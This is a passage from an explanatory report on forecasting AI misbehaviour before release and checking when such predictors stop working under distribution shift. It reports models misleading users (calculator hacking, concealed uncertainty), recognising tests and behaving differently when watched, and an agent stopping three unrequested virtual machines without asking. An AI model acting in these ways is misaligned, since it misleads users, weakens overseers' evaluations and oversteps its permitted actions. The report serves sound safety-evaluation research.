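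This is plausible because calculator hacking involves a tool. The model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for something, so its behaviour may depend on how the browser works. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because the software they used to generate replies differed from the live product's. They say they have since fixed this.

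A change in what users ask is covariate shift, and using more recent conversations can reduce the error it causes. A mismatch between the simulated and real environments is a failure of comparability, because the same opening leads to misbehaviour at different rates in the two. Replaying more conversations would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. The two errors can also cancel out, making the forecast right by luck, as when the simulated environment halves the rate and outdated openings double it.

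The low estimate for changed users comes from one product over a few months. The team used GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December to 31 January and measured GPT-5.4's outcomes between 12 and 26 March. While a single model was in use, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than they changed with the next release, although OpenAI also adjusted the product during those weeks. The researchers concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

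Prompts may shift more when a model gets a new group of users than when time passes. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared sets of prompts from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT models from April 2023 to May 2024. They scored similarity on a scale where values near 0 mean a large shift. The average was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, but only 0.05 between prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo.

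They also trained small models on one set of prompts and compared their answers with those of models trained on prompts like the test prompts. The models with mismatched training lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between user groups. These percentages don't show how much worse the answers were, and the study did not measure misbehaviour. Still, the results are a reason not to apply forecasts based on ordinary ChatGPT users to, say, a company's customers.

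### Can a developer remove the offset?

Williams and colleagues say their simulation did poorly against the persistence forecast partly because of "some fixed bias term", which they don't try to remove in the paper or its appendices. For harassment, the bias does look fixed. The forecasts for three successive releases were 38.6, 29.2 and 36.5 per 100,000, and the real rates were 70.4, 56.0 and 63.4, or 1.7 to 1.9 times the forecasts. Correcting the forecast for GPT-5.4, the third release, by multiplying it by the previous release's ratio would have given 70 and reduced the error from a factor of 1.7 to 1.1.

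Applying the same calculation to the published figures for eight other types of disallowed content makes the GPT-5.4 forecast worse for all eight. For example, GPT-5.2 helped with violent crime four times as often as forecast. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by that ratio would have raised it from 15.9, which was accurate, to 64. Some of these misbehaviours are so rare that chance alone can change the ratio considerably from one release to the next.

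A better option is to simulate the old model as well, and assume that the real rate will change by the same factor as the simulated one:

forecast = real rate of old model × (simulated rate of new model / simulated rate of old model).

Any error that affects both simulations by the same factor cancels, much as a constant error cancels in a time-difference soft sensor. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, so the forecast is 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 = 54, with an error of 1.2. Over all nine types, the geometric mean of the errors falls from 1.48 to 1.39, compared with 1.65 for persistence. The gain is small, with four forecasts improving and four getting worse. The direction forecasts already benefited from this cancellation because they compared one simulation with another.

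OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to cancel distortions they share. It forecasts that the overall amount of disallowed content will stay about the same, while sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses on mental health will fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 for each type of disallowed content and did not adjust for the number of types. With ten types and no real changes, this would produce about one false alarm on average.

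The developer can also estimate the environment error before release by having the old model replay its own conversations. For GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2, and most of the larger errors were in rare categories, where they could be noise. But this check would miss an environment error that affects only the new model, for example if the new model uses a tool in a way the old one did not.

OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation so much. A developer that improves its method can therefore lose part of its record of past errors.

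### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can invalidate a test result even if the prompts are well chosen. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it does not suspect a test and in 1% when it does. If it recognises 2% of the tests, the measured rate is 9.8%. If it recognises 99% of them, the measured rate is 1.1%, although its behaviour in real use is the same. The developer would mistake this drop for a large improvement in safety.

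Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 transcripts in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

| Transcripts | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
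|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (software tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming here means covertly working against the developer or user, and reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. In each of the six groups of traditional tests, the detector labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts as tests. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

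A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while working, so the detector's figures alone aren't enough evidence that behaviour changed. The model's reasoning is more direct evidence, but how often it mentions a test varies a lot between tests. One sabotage test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming transcripts, and 44% of its transcripts mentioned an alignment test. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, no transcripts mentioned one.

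The simulation was close to real use on all three measures, though its rates were slightly lower. In the forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one reply suggests that tool errors and other surprises caused the difference, since they can make a model mention being tested in either setting. In this comparison, however, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. A new model reads earlier replies that a different model wrote, and it might detect the difference.

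Evaluation awareness can also change during training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% in one training run. In the example above, a rise of that size would lower the measured misbehaviour rate from 9.8% to 8.1% even if behaviour in real use stayed the same. A developer who compared checkpoints on the same test could mistake the drop for progress.

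By September 2026, evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, had become serious enough to undermine outside testing. According to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed much more evaluation awareness than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the true rate may be higher because Astra writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

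### Simulating tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and websites, whose earlier state the developer often can't recreate. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. The simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. GPT-5.4 then compared pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and had to identify the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information and 49.5%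 of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That result shows that GPT-5.4 could not tell the difference, but a more capable model might. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its misbehaviour rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones, which is more relevant to forecasting. The original conversation also helps the imitator less when the new model's approach is very different from the old one's.

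OpenAI has continued to use the method for agents. In a simulation of internal use, GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it picked three others without asking and stopped the work running on them. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. The real decline in misbehaviour could be smaller. If the graders relied on written reasoning, as they did for misaligned behaviour in the ChatGPT study, they may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour because its reasoning reveals less.

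### Public conversations as a stand-in

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use the public WildChat dataset. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Predictions based on these replies had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

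Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The correlation between forecasts from WildChat and the real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. So if the forecast was 10 per 100,000, the real rate could easily be 1 or 100. When they ranked the models separately for each type of misbehaviour, the average rank correlation was 0.57. This is better evidence that the forecasts capture differences between models, because it can't come from some misbehaviours always being more common than others.

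Testing a model on old conversations can reveal new problems. On WildChat, GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often as in real use, although the models in the original conversations did not do this. But prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six types of misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks as for the other types. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% were a single greeting.

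Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 for misaligned behaviour but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. A grader that sees only a confident answer can hardly tell that the model is hiding its doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for provoking serious misbehaviour, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts, so the agreement is not strong evidence that WildChat can predict rare and dangerous behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got almost the same order with a second judge,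 but it was also an OpenAI model.

### New and rare misbehaviour

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only important new misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. They found that their audit of simulated replies would have caught it before release. However, they checked this in hindsight and on a fairly common behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how well the audit would detect something rarer or better hidden.

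Researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 of GPT-5.4's replies, and an audit of roughly 700,000 real conversations found none. A misbehaviour that common should appear about 20 times in such a sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But the conclusion also depends on the audit catching every behaviour that appears at least ten times, which the researchers did not test.

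OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure failures less common than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so rarer ones need other methods. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would happen about ten times a month in a product with a hundred million monthly conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and reweighting the results. This works only if old conversations contain situations that could trigger the failure. There may be none if a new model comes with a tool that no earlier model had, and the researchers warn against treating their results as evidence about such changes.

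OpenAI built the simulation, supplied the conversations and graded the outcomes with its own GPT-5 model. It had validated the graders for earlier reports, but an accurate forecast is no evidence that the graders are right, because the forecast and the measured outcome both depend on the same grader. If that grader misses half of all deceptive replies before and after release, the forecast can match the measured outcome perfectly even though both are half the true rate. Detecting this would require checking a sample of the conversations by other means, including replies the grader did not flag.

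## How can an evaluator tell that a predictor has stopped working?

An evaluator can check a predictor most directly by comparing its forecasts with slow outcomes from the new conditions. Until some of these outcomes are available, the evaluator can use methods that don't require them, but each relies on an assumption and fails when that assumption is wrong. A few dozen outcomes allow much firmer conclusions than these methods do.

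### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most research on estimating accuracy without outcomes concerns classifiers, which assign each case to a category and give a probability for their answer. A rule that forecasts whether a model will pass a test is a classifier, so these methods apply to it.

The simplest estimate of a classifier's accuracy is its average confidence. If it is 80% sure on average, it should be right 80% of the time. But classifiers are often overconfident on unfamiliar cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence instead, which has three steps.

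1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on old cases with known outcomes.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of old cases with confidence above t equals that accuracy.
3. Use the share of new cases with confidence above t as the estimate of the new accuracy.

Suppose a classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 old cases, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 800 of the 1,000. If its confidence is above 0.7 on only 650 of 1,000 new cases, its estimated accuracy on those is 65%. The method matches only the totals, so the 800 confident answers need not be the 800 correct ones. It assumes that the share of cases above 0.7 still equals the accuracy under the new conditions.

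On new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. Garg and colleagues report errors of 0.4 to 5.8 points for most kinds of shift. Errors rose to about 7 to 18 points when the new photographs showed subtypes that were missing from training. An example would be a classifier that learned "dog" from photographs of terriers and was then tested on poodles.

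They also analysed a simple model in which a classifier relies on one dependable cue and one undependable cue. The method still estimates accuracy correctly if only the undependable cue becomes less informative, but it overestimates accuracy if the strongest values of the dependable cue disappear. As their impossibility result implies, an evaluator can't tell from the unlabelled cases alone which kind of shift has occurred.

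### Accuracy and agreement on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. For many shifts, the models fell close to a straight line,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

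An evaluator who knows the line's coefficients, a and b, needs only a new model's accuracy under the original conditions to predict its accuracy under the new ones. To fit the line, the evaluator needs results from some earlier models under the new conditions. Applying the line to a new model assumes that the model falls on it. That assumption can fail when the new model was trained on different kinds of data. On wildlife photographs, for example, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife.

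Under some shifts, models' accuracy on familiar data has no linear relationship with their accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumours in tissue images. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to estimate the line without new outcomes. The method measures how often two models give the same answer, which does not require knowing the correct one. Across more than 20 benchmarks, when accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks usually followed almost the same line. The evaluator can therefore fit a and b to the agreement rates and apply them to a model's old accuracy to estimate its new accuracy.

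For photographs with artificial fog, for example, the agreement line had slope a = 0.870 and intercept b = −0.239. A model with 90% accuracy on clear photographs has Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, so its predicted accuracy on the foggy ones is Φ(0.870 × 1.28 − 0.239), or about 81%. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 80%.

An evaluator using the method can also check whether the agreement rates form a line, and should not trust the estimate if they don't. For the tumour images, a line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement, so an evaluator could have seen the problem before any outcomes arrived. The average error there was 5.5 points, compared with about 2 points or less for most shifts that followed a line.

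A developer can use this method with checkpoints from a single training run instead of many separate models. Baek and colleagues did this in two experiments and predicted the checkpoints' accuracy on shifted photographs with average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points.

The method assumes that the agreement and accuracy lines coincide, which Baek and colleagues observed repeatedly but did not derive. Models that have learned the same mistake will agree with each other and still be wrong. The lines also failed to match for classifiers other than neural networks, such as random forests and nearest neighbours.

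### When better old scores mean worse new ones

The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can even become negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images. They corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and built the data so that an image's region was a misleading clue to its label. The correlation was negative among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. It was positive when the labels were not corrupted, and positive but weaker among models that had not fitted all the corrupted labels.

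One explanation is that memorising wrong labels makes a model rely slightly on many irrelevant features. Suppose a positive score means a correct answer, and the model scores +1 on an example but gives a weight of 0.02 to each of 100 irrelevant features. If these features vary independently in the old data with a standard deviation of 1, their total effect is typically about 0.2, which rarely changes the answer. If a shift moves all of them by one unit in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 2 to −1 and the answer becomes wrong.

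In simulations with mislabeled data, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data. An evaluator who assumed that the two accuracies rise together, as they usually do, would have chosen the wrong model.

### Evidence from language models

Some signals are useful for evaluating language models, but their meaning can change between data sets. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between answers, instead of known correct answers, to set a model's confidence. When the language of the problems changed, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 with this method and 0.14 with the probabilities the model gave its own words. But a variant that converted those probabilities into expected agreement did worse than the raw probabilities when the set of mathematics problems changed.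 The paper suggests that the relation between the probabilities and agreement changes across data sets, which is concept shift. It also notes that its statistical guarantee does not hold under distribution shift.

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) measures dispersion, which is how widely a model's internal representations are spread out, for groups of questions with different shares of correct answers. For three Llama models and three unfamiliar data sets, groups with more correct answers had greater dispersion. In one set of results, dispersion for the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.0762 when 30% of answers were correct to 0.0893 when all were, a difference about eight times its standard error. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 0.1901 to 0.1938, about one and a half standard errors. The larger model had less than half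 the dispersion of the smaller one even when all its answers were correct, so an evaluator would have to calibrate the signal for each model.

Some shifts can't be detected by measuring the text. Suppose doctors and patients ask an assistant the same questions in the same words, but an answer that is safe for a doctor may harm a patient. If the share of patients rises, the text won't show it. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that such hidden variables can distort evaluations that correct only for visible changes, and proposes a bound on performance that allows for them. To use the bound, an evaluator has to assume how strong the hidden influence is, unless outcomes are available to estimate it.

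### Correcting an average with a few outcomes

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of outcomes to correct an average prediction. It starts from an identity that holds for any predictor f, however bad:

E[y] = E[f(x)] + E[y − f(x)].

The average outcome equals the average prediction plus the average residual. Predictions are cheap, so the evaluator can calculate the first average from N new cases. The second requires slow outcomes, so the evaluator obtains them for a random sample of n cases. The estimate is

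θ̂ = (mean prediction over N cases) + (mean residual over n cases).

If the two sets of cases are independent, its variance is

Var(f(x))/N + Var(y − f(x))/n.

Suppose an automatic grader predicts that a model answers 62% of 10,000 new questions correctly. Experts check 100 other questions drawn at random from the same source, and the residuals have a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.05 = 0.57. The standard error from the experts' sample is 0.3/√100 = 0.03, and the 10,000 predictions add almost nothing to it, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.57 ± 0.06.

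If the evaluator used only the experts' 100 verdicts, the interval would be about 0.10 on each side. The evaluator would need roughly 265 expert verdicts to match the combined method's precision. If the grader's residuals vary as much as the outcomes do, the grader adds nothing, and if they vary more, the experts' verdicts alone are more precise.

The result applies only to the average. If the grader is too low by 0.05 on half the questions and too high by 0.15 on the other half, the mean residual is still −0.05. An evaluator who cares about each half needs a separate sample from each.

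### Why the outcomes must come from the new conditions

If the 100 expert verdicts come from the old conditions, their mean residual estimates the old bias. Suppose the old bias was −0.05 and the new bias is −0.20. The true average is then 0.42, but the evaluator still reports 0.57 ± 0.06.

The old correction can fail even if the grader's error rates stay the same. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. An old model was right 75% of the time, and the grader accepted 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75% of its answers, so the mean residual was zero. A new model is right only 50% of the time, but the grader accepts 60% of its answers. Adding the old mean residual leaves the estimate at 60%, ten points too high.

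*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an estimator that avoids this error. If the grader accepts a share q₁ of right answers and a share q₀ of wrong ones, its overall acceptance rate p satisfies

p = q₁θ + q₀(1 − θ), so θ = (p − q₀)/(q₁ − q₀),

where θ is the true share of right answers. In the example, θ is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5, which is correct. In the paper's simulations, this estimator remained unbiased when the true accuracy of the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75% while that of the test set was 50%. Most existing estimators did not, because they assume equal accuracy in both sets.

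This correction assumes that q₁ and q₀ stay the same, but a new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot. If the grader accepts 50% of the new model's wrong answers, the acceptance rate is 70%, and the formula gives 67% instead of the true 50%. An evaluator can detect this error only by collecting new expert verdicts.

### Combining many cheap ratings

An evaluator may want to know how models compare on particular kinds of prompt, for which there are rarely enough human ratings. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, combine a small number of human ratings with many automatic ones. They describe the quality of model i on prompt j, as judged by rater k, with

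Ψ(i, j, k) = Σᵣ Θ(i, r)·A(j, r)·Γ(k, r).

Θ measures how good the model is at skill r, A measures how much the prompt demands that skill, and Γ measures how much the rater values it. The method first estimates all three from the automatic ratings, then keeps Θ and A fixed and uses the human ratings only to estimate Γ for human raters.

Suppose a prompt requires accuracy and style equally. Model A has 2 units of accuracy and 1 of style, while model B has 1 and 2.5. An automatic rater that weights accuracy at 0.5 and style at 1 scores A at 2 and B at 3. If human ratings show that people weight accuracy at 1 and style at 0.5, A scores 2.5 and B scores 2.25. The automatic ratings helped to measure both models' skills even though they ranked the models in the wrong order.

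Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on one image-generation benchmark and two text benchmarks. On the image benchmark and one text benchmark, 10% of the human ratings were enough to distinguish models within some categories of prompt. On that text benchmark, 10% was less than one rating for every two prompts.

They also withheld all human ratings of one model at a time and predicted its average result from the automatic ratings. The predictions were close to the human results on all three benchmarks. This is encouraging, but two of the benchmarks covered only four models each. The third covered ten, including four Claude models, so when the researchers withheld one Claude model, the other three remained in the data. The test is therefore weaker evidence that the predictions would be accurate for an unfamiliar family of models.

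Unlike prediction-powered inference, this method can be wrong on average, because a few skills may not describe the models well and the automatic raters may share a bias. The researchers also warn that their intervals can be too narrow when automatic ratings are limited.

### How many outcomes reveal a bias

An evaluator can test for a lasting bias by checking whether the mean residual differs from zero. With n independent residuals of standard deviation σ, the mean has a standard error of σ/√n. At the 5% level, the test raises an alarm when the mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To detect a bias of δ 80% of the time, δ has to exceed that limit by another 0.84 standard errors:

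δ = (1.96 + 0.84)·σ/√n, so n = 7.84σ²/δ².

With σ = 0.10, a bias of 0.05 requires 7.84 × 4 = 31.4, or 32 outcomes. Halving the bias quadruples the number.

| Bias to detect | Outcomes needed if σ = 0.10 | Outcomes needed if σ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8 | 71 |
| 0.05 | 32 | 283 |
| 0.02 | 196 | 1,764 |

A refinery with three laboratory results a day collects 32 results in 11 days. A developer who gets one final score per training run would need 32 runs. Detecting a rise in rare misbehaviour from 10 to 15 per 100,000 conversations takes more than 300,000 graded conversations.

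The formula assumes independent residuals. If the correlation between successive residuals is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the evaluator needs about three times as many residuals. Checkpoints from one training run are likely to be strongly correlated, so 32 of them may provide little more information than one.

The test will miss a bias of this size one time in five. An evaluator who repeats it after every new outcome will eventually get a false alarm, so continuous monitoring needs a method designed for repeated checks, such as a cumulative sum with a suitable alarm limit. The test can also miss a change in slope, which can leave the mean residual near zero.

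### Validation that imitates the shift

Before using a predictor, an evaluator can test it on a shift that has already happened. The cases withheld from fitting should differ from those used to fit it in the same way that future cases will. A random split can favour a predictor that fails later, as happened with the catalytic cracking sensors.

| Planned use | Cases to withhold |
|---|---|
| Another developer's models | Every model in one family, then every model in the next |
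| Next year's models | Everything after a cut-off date |
| A new training method | Every model trained with one of the existing methods |
| A new group of users | Every conversation from one group |

Several of the data sets that Miller and colleagues used test models on data from times or places absent from the training data. Models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 were tested on images from 2016 to 2018 and scored by their accuracy in the worst region. Other models were tested on animal photographs from camera traps not used in training. For the tumour images, a random split would have given many models 95% accuracy and hidden the fact that some performed at about chance on images from a new hospital.

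Garg and colleagues give an example of what happens when the withheld cases are too similar to the rest. They took an existing method of estimating accuracy, which had an average error of 24.4 points on unfamiliar subtypes of objects, and fitted a correction to it using outcomes for familiar subtypes. The correction reduced the error only to 13.3 points. Average thresholded confidence had an error of 10.2 points without any such correction.

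The number of withheld groups matters more than the number of cases. A thousand checkpoints from five model families provide only five tests of how well a rule works on an unfamiliar family. If the errors in those tests are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 15 points, the average of 5.4 hides the main finding, that the rule failed badly for one of the five families.

The next shift may not resemble any past one. Before the first reasoning models, an evaluator could have withheld any existing training method and still learned little about reinforcement learning for reasoning. Reusing the same withheld groups to improve the predictor also weakens the test, because the evaluator will tend to keep changes that happen to suit those groups.

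### Forecasts fixed in advance

An evaluator who knows the outcomes can, even unintentionally, choose the version of a predictor that fits them best. Recording the forecast before seeing the outcomes prevents this. The record should include the predictor's exact version, the definition of the outcome, the baseline for comparison and the error that will count as failure.

Chan proposes that regulators could use such forecasts to check how well a developer understands its model. The developer submits a model and its test results, and the regulator prepares a more varied set of tests. The developer sees a description of these tests but cannot run them, and predicts whether the model will succeed at each task. The regulator can also limit the developer's time, computing power and access to the model. If the predictions are little better than chance, the regulator might require more tests or closer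 monitoring, or block the release.

The accuracy expected by chance depends on how often the model succeeds. If it succeeds at 80% of the tasks, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. A guesser can also score well by luck when there are few tasks. If the model succeeds at half of 20 tasks, someone guessing at random will get at least 14 predictions right about 6% of the time.

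Probabilities carry more information than yes-or-no answers. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends scoring rules that reward forecasters for stating what they believe, such as the Brier score. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 or 0), so lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 has an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 1 averages 0.30. Even the best possible forecast averages 0.21 here, so a score above zero doesn't prove that the forecaster lacks understanding.

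The direction of an error also matters, because underestimating a dangerous ability can do more harm than overestimating it. But if a regulator penalises only underestimates, developers will learn to predict that every model is dangerous. Chan suggests that regulators also judge the reasoning behind a forecast, or penalise developers who consistently overestimate.

Chan reasonably objects that the regulator could run more tests and skip the forecasts. That may well be better for a decision about one model. A record of forecasts is more useful when some conditions can't be tested, because it gives some indication of how far to trust the developer's predictions about those conditions.

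### A stated range of use

A predictor can remain useful after a shift if it gives forecasts only where they are likely to be accurate. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six self-driving systems, each with an average success rate of 62.5%. One system's failures depend mainly on how winding the road is, so passengers can avoid using it on winding roads. Another fails without any clear pattern, so its passengers cannot tell which journeys are safe.

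The paper uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which a system should work. Formally, this is the largest set of cases in which expected performance is at least ω and the average error in predicting performance is at most σ. For a proxy predictor, forecast accuracy matters more than the level of the outcome. An evaluator might state that a predictor applies to models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, trained on a particular corpus, with a loss above 2.1 and no reinforcement learning. Outside these conditions, the predictor abstains (gives no forecast).

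Software can check some of these limits automatically. For user prompts, one of the measures Seegmiller and Preum used is perplexity, which is high when a language model gives a text low probability. If the model was trained on old prompts, high perplexity on new ones suggests that users are asking for different things. But such checks detect only changes in the signals, so the stated range should also cover facts that may not show up in them, such as the training method and the grader version. It should also include an expiry rule. With σ = 0.10, for example, the evaluator could withdraw the predictor if the mean of the next 32 residuals is more than 0.035 from zero.

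Abstaining makes a predictor look more accurate, so the evaluator should report how often the predictor abstains. Suppose a rule has an average error of 3 points on 70 cases within its range and would average 12 points on 30 cases outside it. Its average error is 3 points if it abstains on those 30 cases and 5.7 points if it does not. A rule that abstained on 95 of the 100 cases might have an even smaller error and still be nearly useless.

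Someone still has to decide on the 30 cases without a forecast. Measuring their slow outcomes takes time and money, but the evaluator needs those results from the new conditions to correct the predictor or extend its range.
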